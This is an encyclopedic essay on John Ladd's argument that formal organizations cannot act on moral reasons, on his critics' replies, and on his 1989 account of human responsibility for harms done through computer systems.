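# John Ladd on Formal Organizations and Individual Moral Responsibility

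## Ladd's 1970 argument about formal organizations

John Ladd was an American moral philosopher who spent most of his career at Brown University. His first book, *The Structure of a Moral Code* (1957), was a study of Navajo ethics. He later turned to applied ethics and wrote about who is responsible when a large system does harm. In 1970 he argued that companies, government agencies and similar bodies cannot act on moral reasons, because the standard for judging their decisions excludes such reasons. In 1989 he argued that people remain responsible for what computers do.

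Ladd made the earlier argument in *Morality and the Ideal of Rationality in Formal Organizations*, a 1970 article in the philosophy journal *The Monist*. He examined the relation between individuals and the bureaucracies they work in or deal with, asking what people inside and outside an organization owe it, and what it owes them and the public.

Later writers mostly read the article for what it implies about corporate moral agency, the capacity of an organization, as distinct from its members, to act on moral reasons and bear blame. Ladd wrote it nine years before Peter French argued in 1979 that corporations are moral persons, although Hasnas (2012), in *Reflections on Corporate Moral Responsibility and the Problem Solving Technique of Alexander the Great*, lists Ladd among French's critics. Ladd based his argument on what theorists of administration themselves considered a good decision.

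### The picture of bureaucracy

Ladd took the model of bureaucracy he criticised from the sociologist Max Weber and the administrative theorist Herbert Simon. Weber had described a form of administration in which officials hold ranked offices, apply written rules and keep their private feelings out of their work. He offered it as an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model for comparison with real offices. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Simon analysed organizations in terms of decisions. In his view, a decision rests on factual premises about what an action will bring about and value premises about what is worth bringing about, and someone who takes a job accepts the value premises that come with it. Simon therefore called a decision organizationally rational when it is directed at the organization's goals, whatever the person making it wants.

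A *formal organization*, in this tradition, is a body, such as a company or a government agency, that people have deliberately structured to reach specific goals. A circle of friends does not qualify, since nobody set it up to produce a result. Under the *ideal of rationality*, an organization's decision is right if it serves the organization's goals efficiently. This standard applies only to means, so an arms maker can use it to choose between two factory layouts but not to decide whether to make arms.

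Ladd treated this standard as the rules of a *language-game*, Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for a practice whose rules determine what people can sensibly say and do within it. In chess, for example, a player may spare an opponent's rook out of pity, but pity is not a reason for a move within the game, and a commentator who praised the move as kind would no longer be talking about chess. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, Ladd had in mind a Weberian ideal type that operates much like such a game.

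### The argument in five steps

The business ethicist Thomas Donaldson gave Ladd's argument a compact form in *Corporations and Morality* (1982). He called the position the structural restraint view, because on this view an organization's structure prevents it from being a moral agent. Donaldson himself rejected it. In paraphrase, his five steps run roughly as follows:

1. A corporation is a formal organization.
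2. A formal organization makes its decisions within a language-game, and the rules of that game fix what counts as a reason for a decision.
3. Under those rules, a consideration counts as a reason only if it bears on the efficient pursuit of the organization's goals.
4. Moral principles are not reasons of that sort, so a formal organization cannot decide anything on moral grounds.
5. A moral agent must be able to decide on moral grounds, so corporations cannot be moral agents.

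Ladd's argument depends mostly on the claim, which he presents as a matter of logic, that only goal-related considerations count as reasons. In a sentence that Hasnas quotes, he calls it "improper to expect organizational conduct to conform to the ordinary principles of morality", meaning logically improper. He is not accusing managers of greed, and kinder managers would not change the result. A manager who cuts a price out of pity, with no gain to the firm, has made a mistake by the firm's standard, just as the chess player who spared the rook has played badly.

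Hasnas explains the same point in terms of capacities. A corporation can judge empirically how best to reach a given goal, but on Ladd's view it has no mechanism for evaluating a normative proposition, a claim about what anyone ought to do. It therefore cannot form an intention to act rightly or wrongly in the moral sense. Ladd's claim is stronger than this wording suggests, because it implies that a company could not solve the problem by adding a mechanism such as an ethics committee. A committee whose advice bound the company for moral reasons would be playing a different game from the one that, for Ladd, makes the company a formal organization. Critics have disputed this claim more than any other part of the argument.

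According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ladd accepted that organizations can use the language of goals and strategies, and can even treat moral considerations as limits on their actions. He did not count this as an authentic use of moral language, because it only reflects the conventional norms of the surrounding society. A ban on bribery in a company's staff manual, for example, works like a spending cap, in that staff treat it as a limit when they plan. Ladd thought that to be fully moral, a person must construct their own values and goals as part of developing a sense of self. An organization gets its goals from founders, owners or a legislature, and its decisions can be efficient only relative to those goals.

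The same logic applies to organizations with good goals. A famine-relief charity can judge every decision by the number of people it feeds, but under the ideal of rationality its goal gets no more credit than a cartel's goal of keeping prices high. If a misleading appeal raised more money than an honest one, and nobody was likely to find out, the misleading appeal would be the rational choice. Honesty would count only if donors' trust affected next year's income.

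### How a moral objection enters a decision

Organizations do respond to moral criticism, which Ladd explains by arguing that moral attitudes enter their decisions as facts. That people condemn an action is information, like the price of steel, and it matters if it affects the organization's goal. Within the organization's language-game, however, decision-makers cannot ask whether people are right to condemn the action.

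Donaldson illustrates this with a broadcaster whose viewers condemn one of its programmes as immoral. If the company lives up to the ideal, its managers will consider only how the condemnation affects profit, including whether viewers will switch off and advertisers will leave. They will drop the programme if the expected loss is greater than what it earns, and otherwise keep it.

On Ladd's account, the merits of the complaint play no part in the company's decision. If the complaint rests on a misunderstanding but a million households believe it and stop watching, the company drops the programme. If the complaint is sound but comes from a handful of people who never watched the channel and whom no advertiser will notice, the programme stays on air. A sound complaint and a silly one carry the same weight if each would cost the company the same amount. When the company drops the programme,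 an onlooker could easily credit it with a conscience, because it did what the viewers asked. For Ladd that would be a misreading, since a report that the same viewers found the programme dull would have had the same effect.

People who want an organization to respect their interests therefore have to put pressure on it. A fine or a boycott changes the facts its managers weigh when they make decisions, but an appeal to fairness does so only if enough people act on it.

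The stakes of the calculation were higher in the prosecution of Ford over its Pinto, a decade after Ladd's article. Kenneth Goodpaster opens *The Concept of Corporate Responsibility* (1983) with this case. Three girls died in Indiana in August 1978 when a van struck their Pinto from behind and the car exploded. Prosecution witnesses claimed that Ford's engineers knew of the danger and decided, because of the cost, not to modify the cars on the production line or recall those already on the road. Ford replied that no subcompact could have survived such a crash without a fuel leak and a risk of explosion, and the jury acquitted the company of reckless homicide.

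If the witnesses were right, managers who strictly followed the ideal of rationality Ladd describes would have considered the deaths in terms of what they cost the company. A conviction would have brought fines of $30,000, which is very little for a carmaker. The civil lawsuits mattered far more, because a guilty verdict could have affected them and punitive damages could have hurt Ford at a time of falling profits. The managers would have had a reason to change the fuel tank only if sums like these, together with lost sales, exceeded the cost of changing it.

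### The official who objects

A scheduler at the broadcaster might privately agree with the viewers that the programme is vile, but keep it on the air because the forecasts show a profit. In Donaldson's account of Ladd, she has made a *social decision*, a decision that an official makes in that role and that counts as the organization's, not the official's own. Her disgust, like the viewers', bears on the company's decision only through its effects, for instance if it makes her work badly or resign.

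The distinction is a familiar one. Goodpaster writes that individuals make corporate policy decisions, but make them for the corporation and in its name. French later held that a corporation has an organizational chart and rules, often implicit in its policies, for telling corporate decisions from merely personal ones. Thomas Hobbes drew a similar distinction in *Leviathan* in 1651, between the actor who speaks and the author who owns the words.

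Ladd's premises add a restriction on the reasons an official can act on while still acting for the organization. If the scheduler drops a profitable programme because she thinks it wicked, then by the company's standard she has used her post to carry out a private decision, rather than made a morally better decision on the company's behalf. Her superiors can reverse it as an error. She can object as a person, but when she decides as an official, her objection cannot be the company's reason.

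Donaldson points out that this leaves no one accountable. Suppose the programme does real harm, and a viewer complains to the scheduler. She replies that the company made the decision through her, and that any competent person in her job would have made the same one. So the viewer turns to the company. But a company that cannot act on moral reasons is not open to moral judgment either. Its representatives can discuss whether the programme served the company's goals, and it did. Going up the hierarchy does not help, because the scheduler's manager and the board of directors also make decisions as officials and can attribute them to the company in the same way.

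This shielding works only for someone who reasons within the organization's language-game. The scheduler is still a person at work, and ordinary morality does not treat a job title as permission to do harm. She approved the schedule, so she did something even if the decision counts as the company's. Ladd can accept all of this, but the problem he raises is that officials spend their working lives under an organizational standard by which none of it counts.

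### Two standards and what people owe

The scheduler is therefore subject to two standards that Ladd considers incompatible. If she follows morality, she fails by the standards of her job and her act no longer counts as the company's decision, but if she follows the ideal of rationality, she does something she believes is wrong. Being a moral person at home and a rational official at work wouldn't resolve the conflict, because she would still have two opposite answers to whether the programme should go out, and neither standard contains a rule for choosing between them.

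In the abstract of *Morality and the Ideal of Rationality in Formal Organizations*, Ladd calls this dilemma "one source of alienation in our contemporary, industrial society". Alienation here means, roughly, experiencing one's own work and actions as belonging to something foreign. A social decision fits that description almost literally, because the scheduler thinks the matter through, signs the paper and then learns that the decision belongs to someone else. People outside the organization experience the same alienation when they complain about how it treated them and get an answer about procedure.

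Ladd claims only that *certain facets* of the organizational ideal conflict with ordinary morality, which leaves room for much agreement in practice. A firm that makes safe products because lawsuits are expensive still does what is morally required. The two standards always differ over what counts as a reason, but only sometimes over what to do. Ladd also calls the dilemma just one source of alienation among others. Even that modest claim is partly psychological, and his reasoning about language-games cannot establish it. Many officials seem to mix moral and organizational considerations every day without much distress. If so, they may be confused about the logic of their position, as Ladd would presumably say, or his account of that logic may not fit their offices.

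Ladd's premises imply that organizations and individuals have no moral obligations to each other. He compared organizations to machines and computers, and a machine has no obligations to the people who operate it or to those it injures. A company that makes decisions only to serve its goals cannot owe its staff gratitude for long service, though it may have good reason to act grateful if that keeps them from leaving. Likewise, an employee can have moral duties to colleagues, customers and neighbours, who are persons, and can be under contract to the company, but has no more reason to be loyal to it than to a machine.

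Ladd also concluded that because a formal organization is not a moral person, it has no moral right to freedom. People who coerce it by law or public pressure therefore do it no moral wrong, though they may still wrong the people who depend on it. He kept this view when French began to argue that corporations are moral persons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replied that admitting corporations to the moral community would greatly reduce the moral status of human beings and weaken the idea of a moral community.

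## Whether an organization can act on moral reasons

Most of Ladd's critics accept that an organization that weighs only its goals cannot act on moral reasons, but they doubt that organizations have to work that way. The philosopher David Ozar raised the simplest version of this doubt against step 4, the claim that an organization cannot use moral principles as reasons. Founders can give an organization almost any goal, so Ozar asked why they could not make obedience to moral norms one of its goals. A broadcaster with that goal could drop a programme because airing it would be wrong, and its managers would be following the company's own rules.

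A defender of Ladd can reply that only a measurable aim can serve as a goal. Under the ideal of rationality, managers rank actions by how far they advance the goal, so they need to know whether they are getting closer to it. They can measure profit and audience share, but they could not measure "acting rightly" without first making a moral judgment about each action they wanted to count. They could adopt a substitute, such as fewer complaints, but staff might then reach the target by making the complaints form hard to find.

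This reply would also exclude the goals of universities and courts, which can't measure their success at advancing knowledge or doing justice much better than a company can measure its honesty. If such goals don't count, Ladd's argument covers fewer organizations than he supposed. If they do, it is hard to see why honesty shouldn't. A better reply is that turning a moral norm into a goal changes what it requires. An organization that aimed to maximize honest dealing would tell one lie to prevent five, but many people would say that an honest person would refuse to tell it.

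### Changing the rules

Goodpaster objects to step 3, which says the rules admit only reasons that bear on the organization's goals. Even if companies now make decisions that way, people wrote the rules and can rewrite them. Wittgenstein himself held that new language-games appear and others fall out of use, in a passage that Friedland, Myrseth and Balkin quote in *Grounding the Language Games of Business Purpose*.

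A defense of Ladd appeals to the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If a formal organization cannot act on moral reasons, it makes no sense to say that it ought to. But this defense works only against demands on the organization itself. Directors, legislators and employees are people who can change a company's rules, so they can have a duty to do so. Ladd's answer is that a company changed in this way would no longer be a formal organization. This keeps his definition intact but concedes that companies can run on other rules.

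Some organizations already act on moral reasons, at least on paper. Since 2013 Delaware has let businesses register as public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. The law provides no common measure for comparing the three, so directors have to judge how much weight to give each.

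Goodpaster described in more detail what a morally responsible company would look like. His principle of moral projection holds that people should look for and encourage in organizations the same moral attributes as in individuals. He analysed moral responsibility into rationality, the careful pursuit of one's own purposes, and respect, which means taking other people's perspectives into account. Both have to show at four stages, which he illustrated with Ford and the Pinto:

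- *Perception*: the company gathers data on how the car behaves in a crash, and the data reach the managers who need them.
- *Reasoning*: someone considers whether the risk to drivers is acceptable, and the company has a procedure that makes this happen.
- *Coordination*: managers look for a design that is safe and can also compete with fuel-efficient imports, before they assume that they must trade one for the other.
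- *Implementation*: the decision reaches the factory, staff retest the fuel system, and the company recalls cars it has already sold.

Goodpaster thought that a conscientious chief executive could not achieve this alone, because incentives, research and production processes also shape what a large company does. His list shows that companies can have organizational counterparts of moral thought, but it doesn't settle whether they would be acting on moral reasons, since a firm might set up all four stages to avoid lawsuits. Goodpaster himself remarks that most people would feel uneasy about someone who believed in honesty because it pays. By that standard, a safety committee counts as evidence against Ladd only if it can block the sale of a car that would have been profitable even after the company compensated the victims.

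### Simon's model and its rivals

Donaldson questioned steps 1 and 2 of the argument, which say that corporations are formal organizations and that they make decisions within a fixed language-game. Simon's model of organizations is one of several, so these steps are factual claims about companies. Ladd needed evidence for them, which an analysis of the concept of a formal organization cannot provide.

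Organization theorists had developed at least three other accounts of how organizations make decisions by the early 1970s. Richard Cyert and James March described the firm in 1963 as a coalition whose members bargain over its goals. In the organizational process model that Graham Allison set out in 1971, decisions are largely the output of routines that separate departments follow. Michael Cohen, March and Johan Olsen proposed the "garbage can" model in 1972, in which a decision depends on which problems, solutions and people happen to come together.

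These models don't show that companies act on moral reasons. A firm that runs on routine may be as unresponsive to them as the one Ladd describes. But if managers bargain over goals, some of them can do so on moral grounds, and whether they succeed will vary from firm to firm. Under Donaldson's objection, then, investigators would have to check case by case whether an organization can act on moral reasons, which Ladd considers impossible.

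Friedland and colleagues give a more recent reason to doubt that all businesses play one game. They argue that "business purpose" is a family-resemblance term, Wittgenstein's name for a word whose uses overlap without all sharing a single feature. Some owners run a shop at a loss for years because they love it, and some firms exist to serve a social cause, although only 23 percent of corporations have an explicit statement of social purpose. Differences in purpose alone do not count against Ladd, because his argument applies to charities as much as to profit-seeking firms. To count against him, companies would also have to differ in what they accept as a reason.

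### Whether Ladd endorsed the ideal

In "Business and Games", Peter Heckman treats Ladd as a leading source of the popular argument that business is like a game and that moral demands therefore don't apply to it. He objects that Ladd leaves people unable to say that a business is acting badly or that its goals are irrational. He also finds Ladd's analysis inconsistent, and argues that business isn't like a game at all.

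Ladd wrote that people "cannot and must not expect" formal organizations, or representatives acting officially for them, to be honest or courageous. This seems to be a warning to the public. The abstract of the same article says that the idea of a formal organization presents an ideological challenge that "desperately needs to be met", and he would be unlikely to write that about an ideal he approved of. Taken alone, though, "must not" sounds like permission for managers to lie, which helps explain how Ladd acquired this reputation.

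This reading answers part of Heckman's objection. Ladd can say that a company's goals are wicked, because he is not speaking as one of its officials, and he can say that its directors act wrongly in pursuing them. The reading also removes one apparent inconsistency, between the claim that moral standards don't apply to organizations and the claim that organizational and moral standards conflict. Both claims can be true because the conflict arises for the official, who is subject to both sets of standards.

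Another part of the objection still holds. According to step 5, a company is not a moral agent, so Ladd can call what it does harmful but not wrong, and people who say that a company cheated them are, strictly speaking, talking about its staff. Ladd maintained this as his own view in his reply to French, so he was not only describing how managers see things. He seems to have accepted the account of how organizations decide while deploring the ideal behind it.

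### French's corporate person

Peter French reached the opposite conclusion in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979). He called a company's organizational chart and decision rules its *internal decision structure*. In one of his examples, Gulf Oil executives vote on whether to join a uranium cartel. The vote can be correctly described both as several people raising their hands, perhaps because one wants a promotion and another is tired of arguing, and as Gulf Oil joining a cartel for reasons that fit its established policy. French argued that since the company's reasons can differ from the executives', its intention isn't just shorthand for theirs. He concluded that a corporation is an intentional agent in its own right, and therefore a moral person.

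Donaldson objected that having intentions is not enough for moral responsibility. A cat stalking a bird intends to catch it, but nobody holds the cat morally responsible. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* makes the same point with an example from Daniel Dennett, in which a small fire under an apple tree in late autumn tricks the tree into "thinking" that spring has come, and it blossoms. John Danley had used the example of a chess-playing computer against French in 1980.

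Donaldson also rejected the word "person", because persons have rights, such as the right to vote, that no company has. He proposed that a corporation can be a moral agent without being a moral person. To qualify as an agent, it must be able to use moral reasons in making decisions, and its decision process must control its policies and rules as well as its outward acts. *Denying Corporate Rights and Punishing Corporate Wrongs* presents this as an answer to two conflicting worries, that corporations cannot be blamed unless they are agents and that treating them as agents means granting them rights.

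Later work on group agency by Christian List and Philip Pettit strengthened the case that a group's decision can differ from those of its members. Suppose a broadcaster's three directors agree to drop a programme only if three conditions hold: it harms viewers, a warning would not prevent the harm, and the company can bear the loss. They vote on each condition separately, and the company does whatever the majority votes imply.

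| | Harms viewers? | Warning useless? | Loss bearable? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | Keep |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | Keep |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Drop |

Every director would keep the programme, but the company drops it. Its reasons include the harm to viewers, and no director accepts all of them. The company therefore seems to be acting on a moral reason of its own.

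The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, argues that a core argument for a separate corporate agent rests on an elementary mistake, the fallacy of division, which is the assumption that what is true of a whole must be true of each part. Three people can carry a piano that none could lift alone, and nobody infers that a fourth carrier helped. Similarly, the directors dropped the programme together by following a rule they had all accepted.

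*Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* accepts that such a procedure can make a group rational but denies that it makes the group moral. The procedure ensures only that conclusions follow from premises, so it would work equally well if the directors voted on cruel premises. Adding moral rules in advance wouldn't help, because something that only follows the rules it was given does not regulate its own conduct and has no awareness of itself. Yet people also learn their first moral rules from others, and a board can revise its rules after arguing about them. The disagreement is over whether the directors' awareness of what they are doing can count as the company's.

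### Who escapes blame

People on each side of this dispute worry that the other view lets wrongdoers off. Donaldson concluded that if companies are not moral agents, the public has to control them from outside, as it controls dangerous machines. Goodpaster replied that courts, legislatures and regulators are institutions too, and asked why they should be thought capable of moral responsibility if companies are not. He added that the law is slow, usually acts after the harm is done, and encourages companies to follow its letter and ignore its spirit.

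Ladd can accept the first point, since his argument covers government agencies as well as companies. Regulation then depends on goals a legislature has set, and the moral judgment has to come from people who aren't speaking for any organization, such as voters.

One can deny that companies are agents and still hold the people inside them responsible. In *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do* (1983), Velasquez argued that responsibility for an act belongs to whoever formed the intention and carried it out through bodily movements under their direct control. A corporation has no mind or body of its own, so its wrongful acts originate in the people who planned and performed them. He also argued that nobody can punish a corporation without punishing its members, some of whom may be innocent. A carmaker that is fined, for example, may lay off assembly workers.

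This view does not excuse a scheduler who deliberately airs a harmful programme. It is less helpful when nobody intended the harm, because Velasquez set negligence and omissions aside when he stated his principle. Companies do a great deal of damage through both.

*Corporate Moral Agency at the Convenience of Ethics and Law* (Caulfield and Laufer 2019) recounts a 1989 exchange between Patricia Werhane and Jan Garrett. Werhane held that people must be able to blame the corporation as well as individuals, particularly when nobody can trace a practice back to those who started it. Otherwise, she wrote, corporations are "let off the moral hook". Garrett thought that managers could bear the moral responsibility collectively even where a jury would hesitate to convict any one of them. The law might then need to hold the company liable, but this would not show that the company was morally responsible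 for anything beyond what its managers did.

Caulfield and Laufer accuse Werhane of deriving corporate agency from the wish to have something to blame. They find the same fault in Pettit, who starts from a "responsibility deficit" that would remain if people held only individuals responsible. They object that defenders of corporate agency assume the need for it, but they do not claim that it is implausible. They also cite Ian Maitland, who argued in 2017 that confusion about corporate personality is "an open invitation to abuses", because insiders can add to the confusion for their own advantage.

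In principle, neither view excuses individuals. French's theory allows people to blame both the company and the executive, and Ladd's leaves the executive subject to ordinary morality. In practice, treating the company as a moral agent probably protects insiders more. An executive who says "the company did it" can point to a defendant that will apologise and pay, and a complainant may well stop there. On Ladd's view, nobody can blame the company, so the complainant has a reason to go back to the executive.

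In a doctoral thesis, Salviato tries to keep both corporations and individuals from escaping responsibility. Salviato denies that corporations are genuine agents but would still treat them as responsible where this is useful. Salviato also assigns individuals two kinds of responsibility, one for direct involvement in wrongdoing and another tied to the structure of the corporation.

### Goals as shared beliefs

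Ladd took the idea of an organizational goal for granted, but work in the mid-2020s has reopened the question of what such a goal is. One answer, from social ontology (the study of how things such as money and companies exist), is that a company has a goal when enough of its decision-makers believe that it does, expect each other to believe it, and act accordingly. Other staff need not share the goal or even know what it is. For example, a courier can serve a company's plans by delivering a parcel, provided someone designed the job for that purpose.

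Those who take this view generally think organizations can be responsible for their goals. They rely on List and Pettit's three conditions for responsibility: the agent faces a morally significant choice, can judge the moral implications of the options, and controls which one it takes. They say an organization meets all three if its board debates whether a plan is right and the board's decision directs the staff. Finland's Supreme Court treated an organization somewhat like this when it ordered a neo-Nazi group dissolved because the group's objectives violated the foundations of a democratic society. Opponents such as David Rönnegard, who restated his position in 2024, still assign all moral responsibility to individuals.

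Ladd would dispute the second condition. He could agree that directors debate moral questions in the boardroom and still say that their conclusions count as reasons for the company only where they bear on its goal. The social account makes this harder to defend as a point of logic. If a goal consists of shared beliefs, the rule about what counts as a reason presumably does too, and members can change their beliefs.

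Employees are not free to change an organization's rules at will. If the drivers of a public bus company decided to drive wherever they thought passengers most needed them, managers would dismiss them, and the police would remove any who refused to leave the depot. Courts, owners and the state help enforce an organization's rules, so employees who want it to act on moral reasons may have to persuade people who do not work there.

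## Ladd's 1989 account of responsibility for computers

Ladd returned to the question of who is responsible for harm in "Computers and Moral Responsibility: A Framework for an Ethical Analysis", a chapter in *The Information Web* (1989), a collection on computer networks edited by Carol Gould. His 1970 article had left officials with two conflicting standards and no rule for choosing between them. In the 1989 chapter, he asked what people owe to those whom a computer system affects. He believed that computers raised a new kind of ethical problem, and that philosophers would have to revise their idea of responsibility to deal with it.

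Mitcham (1995) records in *Computers, Information and Ethics* that Charles Dunlop and Rob Kling reprinted the chapter in their 1991 anthology *Computerization and Controversy*. They placed it in the part on professional responsibilities, together with the Association for Computing Machinery's code of conduct.

### Responsibility and power

Ladd laid some of the groundwork in a 1982 paper on professionals who work in organizations, where he separated accountability from moral responsibility. He saw accountability as a relation inside an organization, in which an employee answers to a superior for assigned work. He thought moral responsibility depends largely on power, by which he usually meant superior knowledge and the ability to affect what happens. In his view, people take on obligations by promising or signing something, but they find themselves with responsibilities because of the position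 they are in.

In the 1970 argument, the broadcaster's scheduler could act only on the reasons her office allowed. By the 1982 standard, the same office gives her power over what viewers see, and therefore a responsibility to them that her job description doesn't mention.

If power alone were the test, too many people would be responsible. A retired engineer who could find the faults in a thousand programs isn't responsible for all of them, and one could argue that she becomes responsible only when she agrees to look. Ladd called power one of the principal factors, so he didn't have to hold her responsible, but an account like his needs a limit somewhere. His *Collective and Individual Moral Responsibility in Engineering* (1982) discussed the related question of groups and their members for readers of an engineering magazine.

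### Negative and positive responsibility

*Negative responsibility* is responsibility understood in terms of blame, punishment or liability for a harm, and the excuses that avert them. Suppose a benefits office buys a program to check claims, and the program wrongly stops payments to a woman, who then loses her flat. The clerk says he followed the result on his screen, the programmer says she coded the rules she received, and the manager says the supplier had tested the program. All three may be telling the truth, and each hopes to avoid blame.

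*Positive responsibility* is the duty to have regard for how one's actions affect others, whether or not blame would follow. A clerk who accepts it phones the woman before he stops her money, even though nobody would have blamed him for not phoning. The duty continues after the harm, when someone has to restore her payments and find out how many other people the program has cut off.

Accounts of what Ladd meant by positive responsibility differ slightly. An early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes it in terms of duties that arise from roles or relationships, while the computer scientist Donald Gotterbarn describes it as a virtue or obligation of having regard for others. If "role" meant a job description, the encyclopedia's version could be reduced to what Gotterbarn, following Ladd, calls "task responsibility" in *Informatics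 and Professional Responsibility* (2001), where people answer only for one narrowly defined job. Ladd must have meant more than that, because he thought people are often responsible for things far removed from their own work.

### Sharing responsibility without dividing it

Ladd held that more than one person can be responsible for the same harm, and that a responsible person need not be close to it. He wrote that responsibility "may be and more commonly is indirect and remote", in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes.

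Compensation, by contrast, is limited to the size of the loss. If the woman loses £6,000 and the benefits office pays her £4,000, the software company owes her at most £2,000. Duties of care aren't divided this way. When two parents watch a child near a pond, each has a full duty to keep watching. So if investigators find that the programmer was careless, the manager who installed the program without a trial is no less responsible. The manager may deserve more blame than a clerk in his first week, but the clerk still had a reason to phone.

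Ladd's point is about logic, and people don't always act on it. Four employees who know that any of them could catch a mistake may each assume that another will, so the office has to assign the checking to one of them by name. On Ladd's view the other three remain responsible, and should still notice if she has no time to do it.

### Presuming that someone is responsible

Ladd argued that when a computer system does harm, people should presume that someone is responsible, "no matter how difficult it may be to determine" who. This fits his view that responsibility is often remote. Investigators who look only at the clerk will find that the clerk did nothing unusual, which is weak evidence that nobody is responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum recommended a similar presumption in 1994, but she allowed that careful investigation might show that a malfunction was nobody's fault. Her version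 is safer because a presumption that no evidence could overturn would tend to produce scapegoats.

The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" is a difficult test for the presumption. Perrow argued that small failures in complex technical systems combine in unforeseen ways, so serious accidents are to be expected even without any large mistake. In *Bhopal*, Ladd applied the theory to the 1984 disaster in which gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in India. He described a great deal of "blame rhetoric" in the press, with Americans and Indians blaming each other, as did the company and the government. Much of this looks like negative responsibility, because each accusation also defended the accuser.

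Someone may still be responsible for an accident that nobody could have foreseen, because people decided to build the plant and keep it running. If accidents are normal in systems of that kind, the owners can know this in advance, even though they can't know which valve will fail. This defence preserves the presumption but limits it, because it shows only that some people had a duty to think about accidents. Investigators still have to find out whether anyone neglected that duty.

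Ladd also warned that talk of collective responsibility can hinder improvements to both practice and technology unless someone also investigates what went wrong. If the benefits office only announces that the whole organization accepts responsibility and is sorry, nobody discovers that the program treats a missing form as a refusal to cooperate, and next month it stops someone else's payments. Ladd's own version of shared responsibility makes it harder to stop at an apology, because it directs attention to what each person did or failed to do.

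### What people hand over to a computer

Ladd thought that replacing human decision-makers with computers creates an illusion that people have "delegated" or "abdicated" their decisions and made computers responsible for the outcomes. He called it "anthropomorphic nonsense" to ascribe moral responsibility to systems, "whether they be technological or social". Suppose an office buys a program to decide claims that a clerk used to decide. Claimants can no longer ask the clerk why he decided as he did, but people still chose to use the program and to let its results stand without review.

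The clerk may have lost the knowledge and control that made him responsible, even though the program cannot be responsible in his place. Later writers call this a responsibility gap. Ladd can reply that someone chose to take the clerk's control away, and that this person is responsible, though less directly than the clerk was.

Ladd also rejected the idea that computers are neutral tools. He wrote that computer technology had created "new vices and new virtues", along with new institutions and new ways of helping or abusing people. He thought people miss this partly because computers are transparent, in the sense that users stop noticing them and so stop asking how computers affect what they do. If the program has no field for a claimant's explanation, for example, a considerate clerk may stop asking for one. A computer can be non-neutral without being responsible, just as a speed bump changes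 how people drive without being an agent. Whoever put the speed bump there can still be asked to justify it.

Ladd still did not oppose computer control as such. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought computers were better suited to fast, accurate processing over long, unbroken periods, and people to handling surprises and tasks that need judgment. Where an error could be disastrous, he insisted that people keep the ability to take back control. His comparison of abilities reflects the machines of the 1980s and is now badly outdated. The case for letting people take back control doesn't wholly depend on that comparison, because a machine that is usually better than people can still fail.

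People who can intervene may also fail to do so. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts that the crews of two nearby warships had identified the plane correctly but did not dispute the cruiser's identification. Their captains believed that the cruiser's sophisticated Aegis system gave its crew information they lacked. The philosopher Arthur Kuflik later distinguished between overriding a computer case by case and overriding it through periodic reviews. Reviews could find a pattern of bad identifications, but they would have come too late to save the airliner.

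### What changed after 1970

The scheduler told a viewer that the company had made the decision. On Ladd's 1970 account, the viewer learned nothing from this about who was to blame, because a company is not a moral agent. The answer in his 1989 chapter works even if the company is a moral agent. Responsibility isn't exclusive, so the company's share would not reduce the scheduler's. Likewise, a clerk doesn't escape responsibility by saying that the computer decided.

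This removes one possible reason for opposing Peter French, because adding the company to the list of responsible parties takes nobody off it.

Ladd still held that organizations cannot bear moral responsibility. The phrase "technological or social" puts them in the same class as computers. In 1970 he had compared organizations to machines to explain why nobody can expect moral conduct from them. In 1989 he used the comparison to argue that people must answer for both organizations and computers.

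The official's dilemma also survives, because positive responsibility makes harm to viewers the scheduler's business without making it a reason that the company accepts.

### Gotterbarn and the X-ray device

Gotterbarn wanted software developers to adopt positive responsibility as part of becoming a profession. He thought they had grown used to avoiding blame, helped by words like "bug" and "computer error", which draw attention away from whoever made the mistake. He traced this habit partly to the belief that computing is ethically neutral, so that writing a program resembles solving a crossword puzzle. He also traced it to a "malpractice model", in which responsibility is tied to legal blame and falls on the person whose action came immediately before the harm.

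He illustrates the crossword-puzzle attitude with a real case. A programmer was asked to write software to move a large X-ray device up and down a vertical pole, stopping at fixed positions between the top of the pole and the top of the table. He tested the program, and it moved the device accurately to every position. After a hospital installed it, a technician took an X-ray, told the patient to get off the table, and then set the device to table-top height. The patient hadn't heard, and was later found crushed to death between the device and the table.

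Under the malpractice model, the blame falls on the technician, who gave the command. The technician can reply that he had told the patient to leave and that the software let the device come down on an occupied table. The programmer can reply that the specification did not mention patients. If this continues long enough, the blame is spread so widely that nobody is held responsible. Gotterbarn calls this a paradoxical denial of responsibility, because people begin by listing several individuals' failures and end by excusing all of them.

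Under positive responsibility, the technician and the programmer were both responsible, and neither's failure excuses the other's. The technician should have looked at the table. The programmer should have thought about what is usually on an X-ray table, and Gotterbarn suggests that he might then have required an extra confirmation before the device moved all the way down. Gotterbarn also holds that knowing about such a failure makes other developers, and the profession as a whole, responsible for preventing another.

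A confirmation prompt might not have saved the patient, because the technician apparently believed the table was empty and might well have confirmed. Users also get used to prompts. An operator of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, testified that she had become used to its many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with safety. A sensor in the table would have been more reliable than a prompt. The programmer probably couldn't have added one alone, but he could have asked the hardware designers about it, which is the kind of indirect responsibility Ladd had in mind.

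Gotterbarn also describes a defence contractor whose shoulder-held missile launcher had to destroy a type of helicopter at 1,000 yards with 97 percent efficiency. The launcher exceeded that requirement, but a software error sometimes made it overheat and fatally burn the person firing it. When the government withheld the last payment, the contractor sued, arguing that the system fully met the specifications. The company did not count the operator's survival because nobody had listed it as a requirement. This is close to the reasoning of Ladd's formal organization, with the specification in place of the goal.

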